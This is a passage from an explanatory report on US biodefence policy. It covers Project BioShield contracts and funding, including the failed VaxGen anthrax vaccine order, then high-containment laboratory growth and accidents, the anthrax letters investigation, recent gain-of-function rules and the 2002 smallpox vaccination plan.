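These figures concern emergency plans, so they do not show that HHS ignored the assessments when it bought drugs. GAO also found the plans generally consistent with the assessments. But the assessments seem to have changed few of the department's plans. They directly informed only one of the seven detection and response capabilities that GAO examined. That was BioWatch, which was already running, and the department used the assessments to confirm that it could generally detect the most dangerous agents.

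GAO recommended that the department write guidance on when officials should use the assessments, and the department agreed. In April 2016, however, department officials said they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely while they developed new analytical tools. They had identified 102 departmental programmes that might affect the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism, and were trying to estimate how much each could reduce that risk. That work was still at an early stage, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

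## What Project BioShield bought

Once Homeland Security had declared an agent a material threat, HHS could offer companies a contract for products against it. Under Project BioShield, the government promised to buy a set number of doses at a set price if a company developed a suitable vaccine or drug. Most federal health research programmes pay for work whether or not it produces a usable product.

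### How the guarantee works

Countermeasures have few ordinary customers, and they are slow and expensive to develop. A new vaccine may take 15 years, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, put the cost at between $500 million and $1.2 billion. A company that succeeded would have one large customer, the US government, and could not know beforehand whether the government would buy or how much it would pay.

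A BioShield contract fixes the price and quantity years before delivery, which sets a minimum value for the product. The company can still sell more doses elsewhere.

The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007) separates market risk, the chance that nobody buys a product that works, from development risk, the chance that the product fails. The original act dealt only with market risk. HHS paid when the doses arrived, and it could cancel the contract and pay nothing if a company missed its deadlines.

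That may not be enough to attract a careful company. Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. The contract is worth $600 million, and making the doses costs another $100 million. The company gains $300 million if the drug works and loses $200 million if it fails, so even with a guaranteed sale for a working drug, it loses $50 million on average.

In December 2006, Congress changed the law so that HHS could pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones. If the company in the example received $150 million this way before the drug failed, it would lose only $50 million. On average, it would now gain $55 million. But taxpayers would lose $150 million if the drug failed, instead of nothing.

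### Where the first $5.6 billion went

Congress provided $5.593 billion in advance for FY2004 to FY2013, then took back or redirected $2.291 billion of it, or 41%. The Congressional Research Service traced the money in 2014:

- HHS committed $3.309 billion to contracts.
- Congress transferred $1.825 billion to BARDA, mostly to develop countermeasures that were not yet ready to buy.
- NIAID received $304 million for basic research.
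- Pandemic influenza preparedness received $137 million.
- Congress cancelled $25 million outright.

These amounts add up to $7 million more than the original appropriation, a small discrepancy that the research service does not explain.

Four-fifths of the money Congress removed still went towards developing countermeasures. But the transfers may have weakened the guarantee. Some developers said an advance appropriation made it easier to raise money from investors, who could see that the government already had the funds. The transfers did not affect signed contracts, but a company still deciding whether to begin work had reason to wonder how much money would be left.

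HHS was also spending slowly, committing an average of $330 million a year when Congress had provided enough for about $560 million. Few products were ready to buy, so moving money from purchases to development was reasonable.

When the advance appropriation ran out, Congress began funding BioShield year by year, starting with $255 million for FY2014. Developers disliked the change. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Pentagon and NASA manage complicated purchases on annual budgets, but BioShield's funding needs are uneven because several products may be ready one year and none the next. Congress partly addressed this by letting HHS keep the FY2014 money until it was spent.

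### Products and prices

The Congressional Research Service's 2014 figures cover every BioShield purchase made with the advance appropriation. The last column below is the cost of each product's contracts divided by the number of doses.

| Product | Company | Doses | Cost ($ million) | Cost per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioThrax, anthrax vaccine | Emergent BioSolutions | 28.75 million | 700 | $24 |
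| Raxibacumab, anthrax antibody | Human Genome Sciences, later GlaxoSmithKline | 125,000 | 530 | $4,240 |
| Anthrax immune globulin, antibodies | Cangene | 20,000 | 224 | $11,200 |
| New anthrax vaccine | VaxGen | 0 | 2 | none delivered |
| MVA, smallpox vaccine | Bavarian Nordic | 24 million | 652 | $27 |
| Arestvyr, smallpox antiviral | SIGA Technologies | 1.7 million | 433 | $255 |
| Botulinum antitoxin | Cangene | 200,000 | 476 | $2,380 |
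| Neupogen, for radiation sickness | Amgen | 541,000 | 157 | $290 |
| Leukine, for radiation sickness | Sanofi | 67,000 | 37 | $552 |
| DTPA, removes radioactive particles | Akorn | 474,000 | 22 | $46 |
| Potassium iodide for children | Fleming | 4.8 million | 18 | $4 |
| Midazolam, for nerve-agent seizures | Pfizer | 776,000 injectors | 58 | $75 |

Half of the 20,000 doses of immune globulin were raw material that Cangene had yet to turn into finished product.

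The figures in the last column cover more than the products themselves. More than half of the Leukine and midazolam money went to late-stage development. Excluding development, Leukine cost about $210 a dose and a midazolam injector about $30. The midazolam contract also included 675,000 vials.

The price per person can also differ from the price per dose. When HHS began buying BioThrax, the licensed course was six doses over 18 months, or about $146 per person. HHS needed far fewer doses of raxibacumab, because doctors give it to patients with inhalational anthrax, whereas a vaccine is meant for large numbers of healthy people. By 2011, HHS had ordered 65,000 doses of raxibacumab for $334 million, or about $5,140 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. The price then fell to roughly $3,270 a dose for the next 60,000.

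Even at $4,240 a dose, the purchase could be good value if an attack came. Suppose every dose would save a life and the government would spend $10 million per life saved. The purchase would then break even if the chance of needing the whole stock before it expired was about one in 2,400. If only one dose in ten would save a life, because antibiotics would have saved most patients anyway or the antibody would reach them too late, the break-even probability rises to about one in 240. Storage and distribution costs would raise it further.

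HHS could buy a product without FDA approval only if the data suggested that approval would follow within a set number of years. Critics warned that the government would fill its stockpile with drugs that never gained approval. Five products had no approval of any kind when HHS bought them: both anthrax antibody treatments, the botulinum antitoxin, the MVA vaccine and Arestvyr. The FDA has since approved all five, so the critics were wrong about these purchases.

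### The VaxGen contract

BioShield's first contract was its largest of the decade. In November 2004, HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology company, $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, but VaxGen never delivered any.

There were good reasons to want a new vaccine. In 2002, the Institute of Medicine called the existing one safe and effective but "far from optimal". Pentagon researchers had found in the late 1980s that a purified anthrax protein could protect animals with fewer doses. NIAID wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. Because vaccine projects often fail, it paid two companies to develop one, VaxGen and the British firm Avecia.

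Under its NIAID contracts, VaxGen had to run the early human trials, show that the vaccine stayed stable in storage, and learn to make it in large quantities. NIAID extended the first contract twice, partly because of problems with the stability tests. VaxGen was still working on those tests, and was at least a year from completing its second stage of human trials, when HHS placed the BioShield order. That order required 25 million doses within two years and all 75 million within three.

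GAO later found that one HHS official had put the vaccine's chance of success at 80% to 90%. A senior VaxGen official told GAO that the company's own estimate at the time was 10% to 15%. HHS had not used an objective scale to judge how mature the vaccine was. When it later applied one, it placed the vaccine at a level where, according to industry experts, a product has about a 30% chance of success and needs another five to eight years.

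HHS officials said they had felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. HHS placed the order three years after the anthrax letters, and NIAID officials told GAO that it had come too early. VaxGen knew the schedule was very risky but was counting on HHS to be flexible.

After the award, NIAID dropped several later milestones from its own contract to free money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to reach. That left the company with less support for the work it needed to finish before it could deliver. VaxGen never had more than 120 staff, and its chief scientific officer left during the second stage of trials. NIAID said the company turned down an offer of paid outside experts, while VaxGen said NIAID refused to fund the work the experts recommended.

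The requirements also changed. HHS wanted to be able to use the vaccine in an emergency before full approval, but when it signed the contract, neither HHS nor the FDA knew exactly what evidence such use would require. The FDA published draft guidance in June 2005. VaxGen asked HHS to pay for the additional testing and suggested raising the contract's value, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *VaxGen asks HHS for compensation after the agency modifies testing requirements*. Meanwhile, HHS was buying BioThrax to fill the gap. VaxGen complained that this made its own vaccine harder to use, presumably because the law allows emergency use of an unapproved product only if no adequate approved alternative is available.

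In May 2006, HHS gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. On 3 November, the FDA stopped the company from starting its next trial because it had not shown that the vaccine would remain stable. Starting that trial was a contract milestone, and HHS terminated the contract in December. VaxGen kept about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements required by HHS.

### Did the contract fail or limit the loss?

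The contract limited HHS's loss of BioShield money to about 0.2% of the contract's value. The rest went back into the Special Reserve Fund, which in June 2007 still had about $4.1 billion to spend by the end of FY2013.

NIAID had also reimbursed VaxGen's development costs under separate contracts. The government had lost two years and still relied on the vaccine it had wanted to replace. GAO reported that biotechnology companies now questioned whether HHS could define what it wanted, which may have made some of them less willing to bid. By October 2007, HHS had not formally reviewed what went wrong, although it planned to seek another vaccine of the same type.

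Payment on delivery may also have encouraged the mistake. HHS would lose little if an order failed, so it had less reason to examine the odds of success closely. For VaxGen, even a small chance at $879 million may have looked worth taking. A large drug company with safer ways to spend its money would probably have been more cautious.

The same payment rule would have made it fairly cheap for HHS to order from more than one company. If two vaccines each have an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. HHS would have had to reserve money for both contracts, and two vaccines based on the same protein might fail for the same reason. Still, NIAID had already paid two developers as a hedge, but HHS then ordered from only one.

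The contract limited the financial loss well but was a poor way to get a vaccine quickly. Milestone payments and BARDA's development funding were sensible remedies because they help companies through the stage where VaxGen failed. With them in place, though, a similar failure today would probably cost taxpayers much more than $2 million.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Five companies accounted for 91% of the money that HHS committed from the advance appropriation. Emergent and Cangene each received $700 million, Bavarian Nordic $652 million, the makers of raxibacumab $530 million and SIGA $433 million. Each product had a single supplier, so if one factory had a serious problem, HHS could not simply order the same vaccine from another company.

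The companies depend on HHS too. Without regular orders, a company has little reason to keep a production line ready for a vaccine that nobody else buys, so HHS makes some purchases partly to keep factories working. For example, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that contains BARDA, plans to buy more of the only licensed vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola virus. ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) called sustaining such partnerships the programme's biggest challenge and urged other governments to buy the products as well.

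This weakens the government's position in price negotiations, because if it refuses to pay what the only supplier asks, it might lose the supplier. A market with one main customer may not be able to support several makers of the same antitoxin, so the small number of companies isn't in itself evidence of favouritism or overcharging.

### Replacing expired stock

By 2007, more than $12 million worth of BioThrax in the stockpile had expired. GAO estimated that, starting in 2008, the government could lose over $100 million worth of the vaccine each year.

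The Pentagon was giving the same vaccine to troops but kept a separate stock. GAO suggested combining the two stocks and using the oldest doses first, so that troops would receive vaccine that might otherwise expire unused. Officials had discussed this in 2004 but were concerned about the separate budgets, the legal protection each department gave the manufacturer, and the difficulty of shipping doses to bases around the world. GAO thought these problems could be solved, though the departments warned that a combined stock might need new legislation. Meanwhile, HHS had told the CDC to keep three expired lots for a possible emergency, though using them would have broken FDA rules.

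The FDA can test some old drugs and extend their expiry dates, but vaccines, antibodies and antitoxins are not eligible. Those products took more than three-quarters of BioShield's first $3.3 billion. If a drug has ordinary customers, its manufacturer can sell the government's supply before it expires and replace it with fresh stock. The companies do this under the Neupogen and Leukine contracts, storing the government's share with their commercial stock, and HHS pays for access to a set quantity rather than for particular vials.

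Drugs that doctors already use have a practical advantage because they also benefit ordinary patients, and the government wastes less if no attack comes. Raxibacumab has no comparable everyday market to absorb old doses.

Once the FDA approves a product, the cost of replacing it usually moves from BioShield to the Strategic National Stockpile's annual budget. This shift happened for two products in FY2025 and may happen for as many as 11 others by FY2029. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that replacing these 13 products will cost $126 million in FY2025 and $947 million in FY2029. The FY2029 figure is more than the $750 million the administration proposed for the entire stockpile in FY2026.

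ASPR's product-by-product estimates add up to $2.8 billion over the five years. In the same document, ASPR gives $854 million for moving and replacing products and does not explain the difference. The higher figure is easier to trust because ASPR itemizes it by product and year. It may be too low, since ASPR reduced its earlier estimates for four of the products and left out the cost of expanding stocks to meet its own targets.

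### How many products?

In July 2024 ASPR said that HHS had used more than $12 billion of BioShield funding to support 39 products. Three were already on the market when HHS bought them in the programme's first years. Of the other 36, the FDA had approved 22, two were available under different rules and six were in late-stage development. ASPR did not account for the remaining six, which may include VaxGen's vaccine.

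By that count, about 61% of the products that needed approval had received it. This is a good result compared with new drugs in general, most of which fail in testing, though HHS would be expected to beat that average because it generally chose products that had already passed early tests.

ASPR's current programme page, *Project Bioshield*, gives different figures: 29 projects, 23 products added to the stockpile and 25 approved. The approval figures can be reconciled, because 22 new approvals and three older ones make 25. The other differences probably come from definitions. A "project" may cover several products, and HHS can buy a product that stays in a company's warehouse instead of entering the stockpile.

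The total depends on how products are counted. *Project BioShield* (2024), a one-page summary from ASPR, names 26, but the total would be 29 if the two forms of each smallpox antiviral and the two approvals for a burn treatment called Recell were counted separately. The summary also says that HHS had bought 27 products and that companies were holding 12 in their own inventories. These figures happen to add up to 39, but the two groups probably overlap, since HHS also pays for what companies hold. Nobody outside HHS can settle the count without a list of all 39 products.

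The $12 billion is $8.7 billion more than HHS had committed by 2014, but some of that increase may not have paid for doses. Since 2013, HHS has been able to use BioShield contracts to cover development costs and to move some of the fund to BARDA's research.

The newer products have wider uses than the older ones. They include burn dressings, a nasal spray for opioid overdoses and an antibiotic that treats pneumonia as well as anthrax. HHS has also added Ebola products, some of which doctors have used in African outbreaks.

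### The budget for FY2025 to FY2029

The 2026 budget plan estimates that the government needs $66.9 billion over five years for medical countermeasures. That total covers work at NIH, the CDC, the FDA and ASPR, not just BioShield, and includes $15.7 billion for pandemic influenza.

BioShield's own budget lines add up to about $5.4 billion, or 8% of the total. They include $825 million for FY2025 and $725 million proposed for FY2026. The share rises to about 12% if we add the stockpile's $2.8 billion for replacing products that BioShield first bought.

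According to the programme page, Congress has not appropriated the $7.1 billion it authorised for the ten years from 2019. This presumably means Congress never provided the money all at once in advance, because the yearly amounts for FY2025 and FY2026 are both slightly above the authorised average of $710 million.

ASPR projects a gap of $33.5 billion between the total need and what agencies would receive if funding stayed at the level proposed for FY2026. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap and the stockpile for $4.2 billion. BioShield makes up only about $1.7 billion of BARDA's share.

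The size of the gap depends heavily on what ASPR means by need. For FY2027 to FY2029, agencies estimated what they would like to spend, without considering competing priorities. BARDA's figure jumps from $1.8 billion in FY2026 to $13.7 billion in FY2027, mostly for influenza and for tools that could work against many diseases. The $33.5 billion doesn't measure how unprepared the country is for bioterrorism, though Congress may decide that much of what the agencies want is worth buying.

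Anthrax products accounted for 44% of BioShield's spending from the advance appropriation. In the new five-year plan, BioShield has only $50 million for anthrax vaccine, less than 1% of its total, though some of its antibiotic money may also help against the disease. But the stockpile needs about $1.3 billion for anthrax antibiotics, antibodies and vaccine over the same period.

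## Laboratory counts and accident reports

Much of the research behind new vaccines and drugs for anthrax, plague or Ebola uses live microbes, so it needs high-containment laboratories. After the anthrax letters, NIAID concluded that the country had too few of these laboratories, and Congress paid for more. Federal departments, states and universities built them at the same time, and no agency was in charge of the total number.

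### How many laboratories

In October 2007 GAO's chief technologist told Congress that the United States had 15 BSL-4 laboratories. Two dated from before 1990, three from the 1990s and ten from 2001 or later (Rhodes 2007, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*).

Most of those ten were not yet operating. Two years later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) counted seven BSL-4 laboratories in operation, only two of which had opened since 2001. Another seven were at some stage between planning and opening. One of these would replace an older laboratory, so GAO expected an eventual total of 13. More recently, Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* put the number of BSL-4 facilities in all of North America at about 15.

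BSL-3 laboratories are far more numerous. The CDC registers those that hold select agents dangerous to people, and GAO published the CDC's figures:

| Year | Registered organisations | BSL-3 laboratories | People cleared for access | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150 | 415 | 8,335 | 25 |
| 2006 | 237 | 1,086 | 10,134 | 31 |
| 2008 | 242 | 1,362 | 10,365 | 28 |

Universities added the most laboratories, going from 120 to 474. In 1998, only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a BSL-3 public health laboratory, but by March 2009 all 50 did. The Department of Agriculture registered another 281 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, slightly fewer than in 2004.

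The number of laboratories more than tripled in four years, but the number of people cleared to work in or around them rose by only 24%. Some of the early growth may have come from existing laboratories registering, because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003. Organisations could also count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory.

Since then the registered sector seems to have shrunk. In early 2009 about 15,300 people at 386 organisations had clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*. The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* later gave a figure of 276 laboratories, which probably means organisations rather than rooms. By 2023 only 8,599 people had clearance. A laboratory can drop out of the count without closing if it gives up its select agents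 or the government takes them off the list.

### Why nobody knew the total

Federal law required a laboratory to register only if it held certain dangerous microbes, called select agents. A university with a BSL-3 laboratory had to register if it held plague bacteria, but not if it worked only on tuberculosis or West Nile virus. Some owners built laboratories to the BSL-3 standard in case they needed it later, but used them for BSL-2 work. CDC officials thought they knew of every BSL-4 laboratory, since nobody would pay for one without a select agent to study. GAO pointed out that they might be wrong, because a laboratory that Virginia was building could avoid registration if it worked only with harmless substitutes and inactivated samples.

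GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they tracked all the country's high-containment laboratories. None was responsible for doing so, and none knew how many there were. Some intelligence officials wanted a list because, after another anthrax attack, they would need to find every place where someone could have grown the spores. In Britain, a new high-containment laboratory must notify the regulator before it starts work.

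Nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed either. Each agency judged its own needs and built when Congress provided the money. In 2009 GAO asked the White House to choose a single body to assess the national need and the combined risk. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) quoted the National Security Staff's decision that choosing a single body was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". The White House science office agreed to review research needs periodically but disputed that the number of laboratories had grown. GAO replied that the number of registered laboratories had risen from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. In 2014 GAO testified that it still could not find a detailed projection of the country's needs.

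Building laboratories without a plan can produce too many of some kinds and too few of others. In 2012, after a decade of laboratory construction, the National Academy of Sciences said the United States critically needed a modern BSL-4 laboratory for research on large animals.

Oversight did not keep up with laboratory construction. The CDC programme's budget fell from $14.2 million in FY2004 to $12.1 million in FY2008, and the number of BSL-3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. The HHS inspector general found that 11 of the 15 universities and all eight of the other laboratories investigated had not fully complied with the select-agent rules.

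### Three accidents

In its 2009 report, GAO studied four incidents closely: three accidents and the alleged crime behind the anthrax letters. It chose them because they were well documented and involved different kinds of failure, so they don't show how often accidents happen.

The first accident took place at Texas A&M University in February 2006. A researcher who normally worked on tuberculosis was helping colleagues spray *Brucella* bacteria into a test chamber. She was neither cleared nor trained to handle *Brucella*, and she became infected while cleaning the chamber. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing, because nobody yet knew that she was infected. Her doctor first diagnosed flu. Tests confirmed brucellosis 62 days after the exposure, when she was seriously ill.

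The university did not report the infection, although federal rules required it to. A watchdog group learned of it about a year later from documents it obtained under the Texas freedom of information law. The CDC then suspended all the university's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

Inspectors also discovered that several workers had raised antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and that the university had not reported this. University officials argued that the workers might have caught the infection elsewhere, and they stopped reporting raised antibodies unless the person had symptoms. The CDC considered this a violation. Only about half of the people who catch Q fever become ill, so the university's rule would have missed many infections.

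The second case involved the CDC's own new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. In June 2007 lightning knocked out its main and backup power for about an hour, stopping the fans that keep air flowing into the laboratory. Builders working next door had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody had noticed. The laboratory had not yet opened and contained no live microbes, so nobody was at risk. Builders damaged the grounding system again in January 2008. The CDC now tests it every year.

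The third accident, at Pirbright in England, was the only one of the three in which a microbe escaped into the surrounding area. Several laboratories there worked with foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, and in August 2007 the disease appeared on nearby farms. Investigators found cracked, leaking drains at the site and a disagreement over who should maintain a key pipe. They suspected that contaminated water had seeped into the soil and that vehicles had carried infected mud off the site. British officials later made one regulator responsible for laboratories that handle human and animal diseases.

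### Live anthrax sent out as dead

Laboratories often kill a microbe so that colleagues can study it without special protection. Two later accidents happened because staff wrongly believed that they had killed anthrax.

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, saw no growth on test plates after 24 hours, and passed the material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. Staff left some of the plates in an incubator for longer, and bacteria grew on one. Dozens of people may have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but none became ill. On 11 July the CDC stopped shipping high-hazard material while it reviewed its procedures, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

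The second accident was far more widespread. In May 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped live anthrax to laboratories across the United States and abroad. Dugway had used radiation to kill the spores, but some survived, and its tests did not detect them. The shipments had gone on for about a decade before a private company found that spores in its sample could grow. Some recipients took antibiotics as a precaution, though nobody is known to have caught anthrax. The Pentagon halted the shipments, and new select-agent rules in 2017 required laboratories to prove that their methods of killing microbes work.

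GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) concluded that nobody knew how many times laboratories had failed to inactivate pathogens between 2003 and 2015. Some failures may have gone unnoticed, because a recipient who handles a supposedly dead sample safely has no particular reason to check whether it is alive.

### What the annual reports show

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, first published yearly figures in June 2016, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). The most useful figures are for 2023, when it received 215 reports of releases. A spill or a torn glove may count as a release, even if no microbe leaves the building. One worker became ill and infected nobody else, and no release spread outside a laboratory.

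That is about one release report for every 40 people with clearance, and one illness among 8,599. The illness rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case. A year with one illness could occur whether the true average was nearly zero or five a year.

The absence of outside infections is reassuring, but one year is not much evidence. Even if one release in 100 infected somebody outside the laboratory, there would be about a 12% chance that 215 releases caused no such infection. A long run of years without one is better evidence. APHIS, the Agriculture Department's part of the programme, reported that no incident in 2024 posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

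Underreporting affects some of these figures more than others. Experts told GAO that many minor incidents probably go unreported. Workers may fear punishment or embarrassment, and universities may fear losing grants. Some workers, like the researcher in Texas, do not know that anything has happened. The 215 reports are therefore probably an undercount. Illnesses are harder to miss, though a doctor can mistake brucellosis for flu. An outbreak of plague or Ebola in an American town would almost certainly be noticed, so the zero for outside spread is probably the most reliable figure. None of these numbers covers laboratories without select agents.

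The University of Texas Medical Branch, which runs two BSL-4 laboratories in Galveston, has voluntarily listed 69 incidents on its campus since 2002, about three a year. The list leaves out incidents in which officials judged that nobody could have been exposed, so the count depends on what the institution decides to disclose. The director of one of the laboratories told Houston Landing that no worker there had ever fallen ill.

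### The Army scientist and the flask

GAO's fourth incident was the anthrax letters. In August 2008 the FBI said that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent them and acted alone. He had died of a drug overdose on 29 July, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI's evidence against Ivins was partly genetic and partly circumstantial. He was in charge of a flask of anthrax spores with the same mutations as those in the letters. He had worked unusual late hours around the time of both mailings and could not adequately explain them. The FBI also believed he had submitted false samples to mislead investigators. As a possible motive, it noted that he was under pressure to help rescue a vaccine programme he thought essential.

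In 2011 the National Research Council reviewed the laboratory science. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to Ivins's flask but could not by itself establish where the spores came from. Someone must have grown the spores in the letters in at least one further step, rather than taking them straight from the flask. These findings weaken the strongest physical link to Ivins but do not clear him, and the council did not review the circumstantial evidence or judge whether he was guilty.

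Other people may also have had access to the flask, but whether Ivins was the one who used it matters less for judging the laboratory programme. The letters contained a strain that researchers commonly used, so the material probably came from a research laboratory, whoever sent them. If so, the government responded to the attack by increasing the number of laboratories of the kind the material came from.

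GAO doubted that better records would have stopped him. The flask had originally held about 30 trillion spores. Someone could have taken up to 5% of them, or 1.5 trillion, and topped up the flask with water, and normal counting error could have hidden the loss. A thief could also have taken a tiny amount and grown more elsewhere. Galveston had a similar problem in 2013, when staff could not find a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever. CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* (2013) reported that staff thought a cleaner or colleague had probably destroyed it during routine sterilisation, but nobody could be certain.

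Screening staff is difficult too. While under investigation, Ivins kept his security clearance and passed a lie detector test. He still held a valid certificate from the Army's staff reliability programme when the Army barred him from its high-containment laboratories in November 2007. A federal advisory board later found too little evidence that such programmes work to justify imposing one nationally. If Ivins was guilty, he was the only known attacker among several thousand scientists and technicians over some 60 years. Any test meant to find one person in several thousand would probably flag many innocent people.

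### Did the expansion add to the danger?

GAO argued that it did because every laboratory has some chance of a serious accident, so more laboratories mean a greater chance of one somewhere. If each laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance every year, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year would be 34% with 415 laboratories and 74% with 1,362. GAO claimed only that the real odds for each laboratory were above zero.

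The White House science office disputed that the risk had risen. The office could have been right if new laboratories were much safer or took over work from old ones. But in the example, the risk per laboratory would have to fall by about 70% to offset the increase in the number of laboratories. Rhodes expected new laboratories to be riskier at first because their staff had less experience.

The number of laboratories may be the wrong measure of risk, though, because accidents happen to people doing experiments. If risk depends mainly on how many people have access, the 24% rise in cleared staff suggests a much smaller increase in risk than the tripling of laboratories does. The risk of an insider attack also depends on the number of people, since each additional person with access and training is another potential attacker.

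The main reply is that the country needed the laboratory space. Companies have to test anthrax drugs on infected animals, and official guidance recommends BSL-3 for experiments in which the animals inhale the spores. Laboratories also have to test large numbers of specimens quickly after an attack, as they did in 2001. Specimen testing justifies less construction than it might seem to, because the same guidance allows routine diagnostic work on anthrax at BSL-2.

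The case for building some laboratories was strong, but nobody had estimated how many were needed, so it is impossible to say whether 1,362 was too many. The accidents described here caused one serious illness and an outbreak among British livestock. The insider risk is more worrying, because the harm from even one more attack like the anthrax letters could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of research.

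### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Recent federal rules deal mainly with dangerous experiments rather than the number of laboratories. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered NIH and other agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a microbe harmful new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Forty projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

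A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes its main terms. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. An independent body will review borderline projects, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Earlier rules relied mainly on a list of microbes, but the new policy covers any biological agent. It also bans federal funding for attempts to recreate the 1918 influenza virus and for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which might in theory threaten all living things.

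The wider scope closes a gap, since a scientist can make a microbe dangerous even if it isn't on any list. It also makes the rules harder to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation found the wording vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it would frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the case-by-case review, arguing that no list can anticipate every risky experiment. Much will depend on the detailed guidance, which agencies have until mid-November to issue.

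NIH proposed a separate biosafety policy in August. Its current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. An accident like the one in Texas would then fall under NIH's rules whether or not the bacteria had altered genes. The public can comment until 19 October.

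Both policies work mainly through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no general federal law governs laboratory safety and that federal policy usually does not cover privately funded research. The administration wants to regulate that research too, but needs Congress to pass a law. Until then, a company that takes no federal money and holds no select agents could carry out some of the experiments the government refuses to fund.

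## The models behind the smallpox vaccination decision

In 2002 the government considered vaccinating healthy Americans against smallpox before anyone had seen a case. The vaccine, Dryvax, contained a live virus related to smallpox. It had killed about one in every million people who received it, and the rate could now be higher because more people had weakened immune systems, according to CIDRAP's *ACIP urges smallpox shots only for response teams, some hospital workers*. Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, told reporters to expect 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions per million, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Officials Detail Smallpox Vaccination Plans*.

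The government could also wait for an attack before vaccinating. The vaccine may still prevent the disease or make it milder if given within three or four days of exposure, and by December 2002 officials said they had enough for every American. Vaccinating before an attack made sense only if it would save more people during the attack than the vaccine killed beforehand.

### From 20,000 people to ten million

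The CDC's expert panel on vaccines, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), rejected wider vaccination in June 2001 because the risk of exposure was low. After the anthrax letters, the CDC asked it to reconsider. The National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* lists the options before the committee in June 2002. It could limit the vaccine to laboratory workers, add teams who would investigate and treat the first cases, or add other essential medical and emergency staff. It also had to decide whether members of the public who wanted the vaccine could have it.

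ACIP recommended vaccinating the response teams and advised against vaccinating the public. Its chairman, John Modlin, suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people, assuming that each area would send smallpox patients to a designated hospital. Mohammad Akhter, head of the American Public Health Association, objected that sick people would go to the nearest hospital instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*. He wanted all emergency room staff vaccinated.

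In July, newspapers reported that the administration was planning to vaccinate 500,000 people. ACIP raised its own figure to 500,000 in October, after Modlin multiplied about 5,100 hospitals by roughly 100 workers each. Paul Offit, the only dissenting member, said the sense was that "the course was already set and we wouldn't make any difference". Akhter's objection was a good reason to include more hospitals, but it didn't require 100 workers at each. The total also matched a number officials had been discussing for months.

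Senior officials disagreed about whether to vaccinate widely before an attack. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly favoured doing so because he doubted that HHS could vaccinate people fast enough afterwards. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, reportedly preferred to wait for a safer vaccine, and Bush worried about fatal complications.

The plan that Bush announced on 13 December 2002 had a military part and three civilian stages:

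- The armed forces would vaccinate about 500,000 troops and other personnel serving in high-risk parts of the world.
- About 500,000 civilian volunteers on hospital and public health response teams would come first, from late January 2003.
- Up to 10 million health care and emergency workers would follow.
- Members of the public who insisted could then have a vaccine, although the government advised them not to.

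ACIP had endorsed only the first civilian stage. At the historical rates, vaccinating the 20,000 people originally planned for that stage would probably have killed nobody and caused at most about one life-threatening reaction. Vaccinating 10 million would have caused about ten deaths and 140 to 520 life-threatening reactions. Fewer than 40,000 civilians had accepted the vaccine by the end of 2004.

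### The case for mass vaccination

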